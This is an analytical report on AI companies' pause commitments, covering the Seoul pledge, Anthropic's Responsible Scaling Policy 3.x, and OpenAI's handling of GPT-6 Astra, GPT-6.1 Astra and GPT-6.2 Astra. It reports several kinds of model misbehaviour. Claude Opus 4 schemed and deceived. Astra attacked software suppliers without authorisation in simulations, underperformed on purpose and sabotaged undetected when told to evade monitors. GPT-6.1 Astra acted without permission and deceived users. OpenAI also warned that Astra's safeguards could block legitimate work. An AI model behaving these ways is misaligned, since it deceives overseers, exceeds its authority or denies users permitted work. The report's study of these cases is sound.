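Whether a company can afford to stop depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do. In a simple game-theory example, two companies each have a finished model with a residual risk of 0.2%. Each can hold its model back (stop) or release it (continue). If only one releases, it takes $500 million in profit from the other. If both make the same choice, neither takes customers from the other.

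Using the earlier figures for damage and liability, managers who count only what their own company might have to pay would put the expected cost of releasing the model at $100 million. For simplicity, assume that this cost is the same whether or not the rival releases.

Now suppose instead that the managers count 30% of the damage their release would add as though it were the company's own loss. The expected damage from one model is $2 billion, so releasing alone feels like a $600 million loss. If the rival has released too, three quarters of that damage would have happened anyway, and the figure falls to $150 million. The results for one company, in millions of dollars, are:

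| | Managers count only the company's own liability | Managers count 30% of the added damage |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 |
| It continues, the rival stops | +400 | −100 |
| Both continue | −100 | −150 |
| It stops, the rival continues | −500 | −500 |

The first column is a **prisoner's dilemma**. The company is $400 million better off if it continues, whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both continue and end up $100 million worse off than if both had stopped. A promise to stop does not help, because each company still gains by breaking it. A penalty can help if it costs more than $400 million on average. The European fine of up to $600 million from the earlier example would be enough only if the company thought it had more than a two-thirds chance of paying it.

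The second column is an **assurance game**. For the company, stopping is worth $100 million more than continuing if the rival stops, and $350 million less if the rival continues. Both companies would like to stop together, but neither wants to stop alone. A promise can work here without a penalty for breaking it, because it gives the other company a reason to expect restraint.

The company should stop only if it is more than about 78% confident that the rival will stop too. Above that level, 100$p$ is greater than 350(1 − $p$), where $p$ is the chance that the rival stops.

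Companies prefer to describe themselves as players in the second game, the assurance game. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 2026 essay that proposes shared safety standards, says that the company makes its decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, and that caution puts it at a competitive disadvantage. A company in an assurance game would say this, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma also has reason to say it, since it gains most when its rivals stop and it does not.

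### Twenty promises at once

The Seoul pledge was a promising design for an assurance game, in which each company's best choice is to stop if it expects the others to stop. The first sixteen companies made the pledge on the same day, so none of them had to go first, and it has no exception that depends on what the others do. If everyone believes this unconditional promise, each company can expect the rest to stop. Promises to stop only if the others do are less reliable, because every company could keep its promise and still continue, expecting the others to continue.

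Stopping requires much more trust among twenty companies than between two. Suppose one company that continues would do as much harm to those that stop as the rival does in the table. Each signatory should then stop only if it is at least 78% sure that all nineteen others will too. If it thinks each of them is 95% reliable, independently of the rest, the chance that all nineteen stop is 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%, so it should continue. If it thinks each is 99% reliable, the chance is about 83%, so it should stop.

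Inspection could make the difference between 95% and 99%. Rivals can see when a company has released a model, but it is much harder for them to confirm that the company has not started a training run, or has stopped one halfway. The ban on development therefore needs more verification than the ban on release. To check it, outsiders would need access to the company's test results and some way of knowing what its computers were doing, and the Seoul commitments guarantee neither.

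Better verification would not be enough if companies were in a prisoner's dilemma with no penalties, since they would just watch each other continue. Verification would also need to cover any capable developer that had not signed, because a strong outsider with no intention of stopping can change whether stopping makes sense for all twenty signatories.

### For and against a competitor clause

The argument for a competitor clause starts from the premise that a company may achieve little by stopping alone. With a three-quarters overlap, the invented company would lower the total risk from 1.05% to 1% by withholding its model. It would lose $500 million, and its customers would move to a developer with no safeguards. That developer would have more money for its next model and more influence over the industry's standards.

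A company in that position might well break an absolute rule, or appear to comply by lowering its risk estimate to just under the threshold. A clause like OpenAI's at least lets the company make an exception openly, and requires its safeguards to remain better than the rival's. The argument is strongest when the rival's model is at least as dangerous and people can already download it, because nobody can then withdraw it.

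However, a competitor clause lets the least careful developer lower everyone else's standards. If all twenty signatories had OpenAI's clause, one release without safeguards could give the other nineteen grounds to relax theirs. Each might find that its own model adds only 0.05 percentage points of risk, which does not sound meaningful, but together the nineteen could add almost a full percentage point and nearly double the risk. Anthropic's 2023 policy excluded other companies' models from the baseline for this reason, though Anthropic later added its own competitor provisions.

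The clause also makes it harder for companies to coordinate in an assurance game. A company deciding whether to stop must judge both whether its rivals will keep their promises and whether they will conclude that an exception applies. A mistaken report that one company has continued could be enough to make the others continue too.

The reasoning about attackers also does not apply to every danger. If a model might escape its developer's control, the danger does not depend on an attacker choosing it over another model, so a second such model adds another chance of disaster. Google DeepMind seems to accept this, since it does not consider rivals' models when it judges deployment safeguards for systems that automate AI research. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, applies to all the categories OpenAI tracks, including AI self-improvement.

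A competitor clause is therefore defensible when it covers the release of a model that people could misuse, if they can already get an equally capable one elsewhere. It is much harder to justify when it covers continued development, because a company at the frontier usually trains a model to surpass its rivals, and if it succeeds, attackers have no equivalent model to use instead.

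## Anthropic gives up its promise to pause, February 2026

The competitor provisions of 2025 softened rules but left them in place. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. Since then it has promised a delay in only two situations, both of which depend on how advanced and how careful its competitors are.

### The promise in versions 2.0 to 2.2

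Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 15 October 2024, five months after Seoul. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it kept the promise to stop but loosened the procedure that would trigger it. In 2023 Anthropic had specified its tests in advance and given them a sixfold safety buffer. Now it would argue that each model was far enough from its capability thresholds. It no longer fixed the tests in advance, and it dropped the precise buffer because it thought the science could not support one. The interval between full assessments grew from three months to six. Early signs of self-replication now triggered only further testing, not automatically stronger safeguards. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research.

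Some of this came from experience. Anthropic reported four small departures from the letter of its policy in the first year. For example, it finished one round of tests three days late and did not design its tests in one field around the sixfold buffer. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of whether it followed them.

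In March 2025 Anthropic dropped another promise from 2023, to define each safety level before it built models at the level below. But it kept its main promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) both open by describing a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures "that will keep risks below acceptable levels". This is very close to the Seoul pledge. The main difference was the exception that Williams and Freund traced to version 2.0, which let Anthropic relax its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

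On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of the two AI research thresholds in its policy, the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. Crossing it would have obliged the company to show how it had dealt with the danger of a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic added that ruling the threshold out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would have liked. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. The old policy may well have been about to require more of the company than it had before, though the timing doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the rules to avoid this threshold.

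### What Anthropic will do alone

In its announcement, Anthropic presented version 3.0 as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. In the policy itself, it gives a blunter reason. The danger from AI depends on what several developers do, which creates a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

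Anthropic therefore separated its own plans from its recommendations to the whole industry. The recommendations describe what it would take to keep catastrophic risk reliably low, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Version 3.0 has four thresholds:

| What the AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to all developers | Does Anthropic expect to meet the recommendation? |
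|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections, such as filters and access controls | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Yes, but without a guarantee |
| Help expert teams make new weapons of these kinds | Extend protections of at least that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near the fourth of RAND's five levels | Not stated |
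| Carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Report on its systems' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the risk | Make a strong argument that the systems will not do this | Yes, but without a guarantee |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Research into better security, log all critical development work, test its models' behaviour, and publish the findings for outside review | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, the company's own staff and the models' goals | It expects only to lead the industry in reducing risk |

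The two middle columns differ most for the most dangerous models. For known weapons, Anthropic promises safeguards it already has and expects them to be enough. For new weapons, it recommends protection that could withstand a well-resourced attacker, but promises only to apply today's level of protection to a wider range of uses.

Two new kinds of document accompany the policy. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out Anthropic's public goals for better safeguards, which the company calls "not hard commitments". A Risk Report, due every three to six months, must estimate the risk that remains from each danger after mitigation and explain whether the benefits of going ahead justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

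This replaces the Seoul pledge's test, whether a model's risk exceeds a threshold, with one that weighs risk against benefit. The invented company whose model carries a risk of 0.2% a year, twice its limit, fails the Seoul test but passes the new one if its managers think the model will do enough good. They could be right, but outsiders can't check their answer against a number fixed beforehand.

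### The three scenarios of Appendix A

An appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors" contains what remains of the promise to stop. Its two promises of delay apply only to "highly capable" models. In version 3.0 this meant models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. A model that helped people make a new biological weapon but did little for AI research would trigger neither promise, although Anthropic would still have to maintain the protections in its own plan.

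In the first scenario, Anthropic has built a highly capable model, or will do so imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, and will delay development and deployment until it has one. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. This is a lower standard of proof than the clear evidence needed for the promise to take effect.

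In the second scenario, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can argue convincingly that it has catastrophic risk under control. Anthropic then promises to match or exceed these competitors' overall risk reduction, as far as it can judge, and to delay development and deployment until it does. The promise does not apply if even one of them is careless or if Anthropic cannot find out how careful it is.

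In the third scenario, a competitor has a significantly better version of a particular safeguard, and Anthropic could adopt it for about the same cost or less. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to catch up, but it does not promise to delay anything in the meantime. This makes another developer's conduct a reason to do more, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not do in their own provisions.

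Suppose a company with these rules has a highly capable model and needs four months to build safeguards that would bring the risk under control.

- **No competitor is close.** It waits four months. If a competitor catches up after two, it may carry on with the safeguards half built.
- **Three competitors have similar models, and all have strong safeguards.** It waits until it has matched them.
- **Two of the three are careful and the third is not.** Neither promise applies, and it may go ahead at once.
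- **It cannot tell how careful the third one is.** Again, neither promise applies.

Anthropic promises nothing in the last two cases, which are the most likely in a crowded field. The second scenario's rule makes sense in an assurance game, where a company wants to stop if everyone else does, but it requires very strong evidence that the others have stopped.

Version 3.0 also reverses the burden of proof. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to keep to its safeguards if it was unsure about its competitors, because the exception applied only when another developer was about to pass a threshold without safeguards. Under version 3.0, Anthropic doesn't have to keep its promise to wait if it is unsure. The collective action argument supports an exception for a reckless competitor, which Anthropic already had, but it is a much weaker justification for proceeding when Anthropic doesn't know whether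 its competitors are reckless.

### Going ahead on marginal risk

Version 3.0 has special rules for decisions that rest on marginal risk. They apply if Anthropic finds that systems like its own are imposing a high absolute risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly on marginal grounds. Its Risk Report must then add four things:

1. how its models and mitigations compare with those of its competitors;
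2. how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk;
3. what good would come of keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier;
4. what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

If the marginal argument plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the report, in addition to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total risk.

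These approvals are a stronger internal check than OpenAI's competitor clause, but OpenAI's clause is stricter in other ways. Anthropic has to describe the competition, but it does not have to rigorously confirm a competitor's conduct or keep its own safeguards better than the competitor's.

A marginal argument that "partly" justifies a decision without playing "a major role" requires the four extra explanations, but no vote by the board or the Trust. Anthropic decides whether an argument plays a major role. The approval requirement also applies to Risk Reports, which Anthropic does not publish with every new model. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, version 3.0 requires it to publish a discussion of the risks, which can appear in the document that accompanies the launch. Version 3.0 does not clearly require the same two approvals for that discussion.

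### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four times in the next five months. Version 3.1, of 2 April 2026, clarified two passages that readers had found unclear, one of them about pausing. Anthropic explained that it would "remain free" to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it, as had been the case under version 3.0. The introduction to Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer in cases that the appendix does not cover.

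The addition describes Anthropic's attitude but binds the company to very little, since any company is free to pause its own work. It does make clear that Anthropic had not decided to keep going in every case outside the appendix. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* later reported on a voluntary pause that the company announced in November 2026.

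The other unclear passage was the threshold for automated AI research, which also determines when a model is "highly capable". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives two ways to meet it. Either Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research.

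Doubling the speed means making what would otherwise be two years' progress in one. This is a steep requirement because progress multiplies. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so doubling the speed would mean an 81-fold gain in one year.

Anthropic raised the threshold in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. Progress must now be twice as fast as it would have been without AI's help, and also twice as fast as the best sustained pace Anthropic has seen without it, over at least three generations of models. Suppose the best earlier pace was ninefold a year, but a chip shortage has since cut the pace without AI to fourfold. If AI raises that to sixteenfold, it doubles the rate, because two years of progress happen in one (4 × 4 = 16). That could have been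 enough in April, but since July the pace would have to reach 81-fold (9 × 9 = 81).

Anthropic explained that it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI at an increasing pace. If AI's help only offsets a slowdown elsewhere, progress may stay steady. That is a fair account of the threshold's purpose, but the change also postpones when the two promises of delay can take effect. A model doing that much of a company's research would already have many chances to cause trouble, and Anthropic would have to address those under its separate threshold for misaligned systems, which includes no promise of delay.

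Version 3.3, of 26 May, had changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Under the February threshold, a model qualified if it significantly helped an expert-backed team towards a weapon far more harmful than COVID-19. From May the model had to replace scarce expertise, so that a well-resourced team could do without one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, but the weapon needed only to be about as harmful as COVID-19 or worse. The change made the threshold harder to cross in one respect and easier in another. A model that gave experts substantial help without replacing the specialist could have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

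Other changes gave outsiders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust more say. Under version 3.2, of 29 April, the Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewer. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction. It also requires Anthropic to show the complete report to at least 200 staff, instead of everyone with regular clearance as before, because Anthropic considers some information too sensitive to share widely in a growing company.

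METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold for automated research. On 9 November Anthropic published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, while calling this uncertain. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this statement on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

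How Appendix A applies is not obvious. If the future models are imminent, Anthropic meets the first half of the first scenario, but Zinner notes that the company did not say which models it meant or when it expected them. The second half depends on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else is close, it has promised to delay until it can make a strong argument for safety. If it lacks that evidence, the first promise does not apply, and the second promise applies only if every competitor at this level is demonstrably careful. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the company was also considering another update to the policy to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models.

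### How firm the old promise was

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for announcing in advance that it would not keep its promises, but he still considers them broken. He writes that people relied on the promises, and that going back on them makes it harder to trust Anthropic and harder for laboratories and governments to coordinate. He also asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic cannot.

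Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it had made the original promises, argued for the change. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky thinks making specific commitments was itself a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. A company that commits to a safeguard years ahead may end up spending its effort on the wrong one. Anthropic gives a similar reason in version 3.0 for no longer listing the controls that future models will need, saying it found such lists "overly rigid". This is a good argument against detailed lists, but not against a general promise to stop if nothing works, which doesn't commit the company to any particular safeguard.

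Mowshowitz summarises Anthropic's own review of the policy as mixed. The policy had led the company to build stronger safeguards and had helped to persuade OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, and California and New York then put that idea into law. But it had not produced agreement on how dangerous any given model was, and governments had moved slowly. These last two points matter because Anthropic's original theory in 2023 relied on a race to the top, and a promise to stop alone looks worse if the others never join in.

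Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends partly on what it had promised. Williams and Freund reasonably argue that the competitor exception had made every commitment conditional in principle. The policy was also voluntary, and Anthropic had always publicly reserved the right to amend it. On this view, the company exercised that right.

However, Anthropic described the old policy differently. In version 3.0 it writes that the policy had committed it to reducing its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels "without regard to" whether other developers did the same. If the company itself understood the promise this way, it was reasonable for outsiders to take it as firm. The commitment not to train or deploy was also in the policy's opening lines, while the exception was a detail.

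Anthropic is probably best described as having revoked the promise without violating it. It changed the rule in public before acting against it, which is better than ignoring it, but the difference is small for anyone who had planned around the promise. A promise to stop is only useful if it holds when stopping would hurt the company, which has not given up much if it can withdraw the promise shortly before then.

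In a second post, on the details of the policy, Mowshowitz calls version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He argues that everything depends on trust because Anthropic can change the contents at any time. He is right about most of the document, but in Appendix A Anthropic says that it "will delay" in two situations, and the rules on approvals and outside review are specific enough that somebody could catch the company breaking them. METR's published disagreement over the research threshold is one result of the new openness.

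Mowshowitz's summary of the main change, however, is too kind to Anthropic. He describes the company as no longer committed to holding back a potentially unsafe model if someone else released one first. Under Appendix A, Anthropic is free of that commitment whenever it lacks clear evidence of a lead, even if no competitor has released anything.

### Version 3 and the Seoul pledge

In the earlier example of a field with two careful competitors and a careless one, suppose that Anthropic has a model whose risk no available mitigation can reduce to a tolerable level. The pledge forbids Anthropic to develop or deploy the model, but version 3.0 allows both if Anthropic explains its reasoning about marginal risk and obtains the approvals. The pledge's thresholds concern absolute risk, and Anthropic describes its new policy as a move away from that measure and towards the risk from the whole industry.

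A second conflict exists even without a dangerous model. In commitment IV, the companies also agreed to publish processes under which they would proceed "only if" they judged the residual risk to be below their thresholds. Anthropic has published a process used to decide whether benefits justify the risk, which could allow a model whose residual risk is not below the thresholds.

Anthropic has three possible answers. The first is that its policy permits it to go ahead but doesn't require it to, so it could still pause whenever the Seoul pledge calls for it. This is correct, and it means that version 3.0 did not by itself put Anthropic in breach of the pledge. But it doesn't address the published process, which is supposed to contain the "only if" rule.

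Anthropic could also redefine its thresholds. The Seoul text does not clearly forbid a company from treating a risk as intolerable only if its model adds too much to the total risk, or if the benefits fail to justify it. But under the text it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and Anthropic says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations would show this.

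Anthropic's best defense is the preamble to the commitments, which allows approaches to evolve if the company publicly explains why. Anthropic published its reasons on the day the new policy took effect. But the preamble refers to the evolving state of the science. Anthropic mentions that testing is immature, but its main reason is competition, which was as familiar in May 2024 as it was in February 2026. If the sixteen companies had wanted their promise to depend on one another's conduct, they could have said so in the text.

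The argument that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy conflicts with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments is stronger than the argument that it does not, at least for the published process. Anthropic could still comply with the pledge itself by choosing to stop when its policy does not require it to. But what was an exception in the earlier policies is the normal case in version 3.0. The Commitments give nobody the authority to decide whether there is a conflict, and Anthropic does not mention them in version 3.0 or version 3.4.

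## What developers did when models reached their thresholds, 2025 and 2026

Less than six months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, OpenAI had a model that might have reached the highest level on the company's risk scale. Anthropic had faced a less serious version of the same decision in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. The table compares those two releases with a model that OpenAI withheld in September 2026 and the one it released in November. Neither company is known to have invoked the Seoul pledge in any of the four cases.

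| | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | Help with biological and similar weapons (ASL-3), which Anthropic could not rule out | Critical in cybersecurity, which OpenAI first could not rule out and then confirmed | None named, but the model did badly in alignment tests | Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, High in AI self-improvement |
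| **Main mitigations** | Filters, jailbreak detection, stronger security | Refusal training, filters, monitoring, limited access to advanced cyber functions | Not good enough for release | Wider monitoring, stricter filters |
| **Who judged them** | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| **What stopped** | No reported pause | Astra work that fell short of new security requirements, for some weeks from 7 August 2026 | The release planned for October 2026 | No reported pause |

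### Claude Opus 4 and the footnote on insiders

In Anthropic's internal tests, Claude Opus 4 was better than earlier models at advising novices on producing biological weapons, one of the dangers that call for ASL-3 protections. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Lovely, 2025) quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, telling TIME that a user might try to synthesise something like COVID and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

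Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a "precautionary and provisional action", although it had not established that the model crossed the threshold. It could return to the weaker ASL-2 protections if later tests showed that the model did not need ASL-3. The Seoul text does not specify what a company should do when it is unsure whether a model's risk exceeds the threshold, and Anthropic chose the cautious option even though it placed some burden on the company.

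The mitigations were classifiers that check what users ask and what the model answers, a system for detecting jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) with a bounty for people who report them, and better security for the weights. Anthropic decided that these were enough and that the model did not need ASL-4. A comment under Lovely's article quotes Apollo, an outside group that Anthropic hired to test for a different danger, sabotage, as advising against deploying an early version because it schemed and deceived so often. According to the comment, Anthropic did not hire Apollo again to test the final version.

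On 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, Anthropic had also narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to protect against. Version 2.2 of its policy amended a footnote listing the attackers that the standard does not cover. Until then, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a very capable employee working for a foreign intelligence service. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The standard therefore no longer covered a skilled engineer who wanted to steal the weights for money, or a less skilled one recruited by a government.

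Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been if the company's security already met the older wording. However, if the company could stop outside hackers but could not reliably stop a skilled engineer with access, it would have fallen short of ASL-3 on 13 May and met it on 14 May without any change to its security. The amendment did not require Anthropic to cancel the programme against insider threats that it had earlier planned as part of ASL-3, but meeting the standard no longer depended on how well that programme worked against such engineers.

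Critics of the Seoul text had worried that a company would raise its threshold before a test. Anthropic kept this threshold but lowered the standard for the safeguard, which has much the same effect on whether a model passes. It published the change in the policy's changelog, but few readers would have known in time that a release was about to depend on it.

Lovely's own complaint is about Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3, which the company had already dropped. A spokesperson told him the 2023 policy was "outdated" and objected to the suggestion that Anthropic could update its policy at any time, because the board has to approve changes. Lovely replies that a commitment means little if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. He judges Anthropic by its earlier policy and does not mention the promise it made in Seoul.

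### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI's case was harder because at the Critical level its framework restricts development as well as release. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

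On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached it. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it also built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a single file.

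OpenAI's framework of April 2025 had promised to halt further development of a Critical model until the company had specified suitable safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote stricter security requirements, paused only the Astra work that did not meet them, and continued the rest. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that "a significant number of workloads" were still paused and that safety and alignment research would restart first. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, a vice-president at OpenAI, described the rule as barring staff from proceeding for "as long as it takes to get there".

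This was a conditional pause, applied to each piece of work separately. If writing the security requirements was enough to specify a safeguard, the April 2025 rule allowed work that met them to continue. If the rule required a complete standard for Critical models, OpenAI should have stopped all further development of Astra until it had one, at least once it was treating Astra as Critical. OpenAI had left that standard to a future update of the framework, and Astra reached the Critical level before the update came.

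OpenAI published the standard in the 1 September announcement itself. Its safeguards must robustly prevent malicious people from using Astra to attack hardened systems, and they must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. In the same post, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". It released GPT-6 Astra two days later. OpenAI had therefore defined the threshold long before the test, as the Seoul text asks, but outsiders learned what counted as an adequate response only when the company announced that it had achieved it.

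### Whether Astra's safeguards were enough

To prevent malicious use, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably, added classifiers to catch misuse that the model fails to refuse, and made the model more cautious with accounts it considers risky. It limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend access later to people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also block legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

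Splitting access in this way fits the sensible reading of "at all" in the Seoul pledge, under which a company applies the test to each activity separately. On that reading, a company can release the rest of a model if the public cannot use its dangerous functions, which depends on how well the barrier holds. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 59%.

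Such a figure is hard to convert into an estimate of risk. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, which is an unrealistic but simple assumption, an attacker who tried eight times would have about a 51% chance (1 − 0.915⁸) of getting past the refusals at least once. The classifiers and account monitoring are meant to catch such an attacker, and they may well do so. But OpenAI's announcement does not include an estimate of how often attackers get past all the layers combined, or a maximum acceptable rate.

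The evidence on the second part of the standard, the model's own behaviour, is more mixed. OpenAI gave Astra the hardest tasks from an earlier cyber evaluation, where it could cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol had tried this in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many alarms for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

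However, Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both results can be right, because models behave differently in different tests. But the difference makes it harder to accept OpenAI's claim that Astra is its most aligned model as an estimate of how Astra will behave in general.

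OpenAI also monitors Astra as a second line of defence, partly by reading the model's written reasoning, but its *Safety overview* (2026) concedes that this has become less dependable. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and it could sometimes complete acts of sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI replies that these results come mostly from tests in which it asked the model to hide, and that Astra is less inclined than Sol to break rules. That is a fair answer as long as the alignment results hold up, but the monitoring is meant for the case in which they don't.

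This shows how much the release depended on OpenAI's own judgment, though not that the risk was above the company's threshold. Outside organisations tested the model, but OpenAI decided whether to release it. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which defines the top cyber level in nearly the same words, requires the company to document why it accepts the remaining risk, and California's SB 53 requires it to follow that framework. OpenAI did not appeal to its competitor clause, although it could have argued that rivals were close behind. In its four announcements about Astra in August and September, it relied on its own safeguards and mentioned neither that clause nor the Seoul commitments.

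### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users accurately what it had done. In tests, it sometimes continued a project without asking permission or used outside tools when doing so was unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that it was more deceptive than its predecessor.

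Jain described a trade-off between persistence and safety. Users dislike a model that gives up when a task gets difficult, and GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less often than earlier models. But a persistent model may also push past limits it should respect. OpenAI could presumably have made the model safer, but less useful, by making it less persistent.

Of the four cases, this one comes closest to what the Seoul pledge describes, because OpenAI withheld a finished or nearly finished frontier model from the public on safety grounds. One difference is that OpenAI did not attribute the decision to a threshold. Its framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists dangers such as undermining safeguards only as "research categories", for which OpenAI was still developing threat models and tests. A model that misleads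 its users could therefore fail OpenAI's release standard without reaching any of the company's published thresholds.

Second, the decision stopped only the release. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training. If so, it treated the problem as solvable with more work. If no mitigation had been available, a rule against developing the model "at all" would have forbidden that training.

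News reports disagreed on whether OpenAI had delayed or cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) described a delay, while Moon's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (2026) described a cancellation. OpenAI's later account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), supports calling it a delay, since it gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding a model back "when we need more time to meet our safety standards".

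OpenAI released GPT-6.1's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement about GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came only days before Anthropic's stock market debut. The timing shows how briefly a company in this market expects to go without a new product, though it does not prove that competition hurried the release.

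OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra alongside GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model for everyday work. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), both are rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a High rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters.

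In September, a Critical rating was exceptional enough to bring weeks of delays and a separate announcement. Eleven weeks later, OpenAI gave the same rating to a model that many of its employees use by default. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads), 20% less than GPT-6 Astra's implied price of $10. GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2. The lower price is a concern only if the safeguards have a gap, because many more people can now afford to look for one.

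### Pauses that followed incidents

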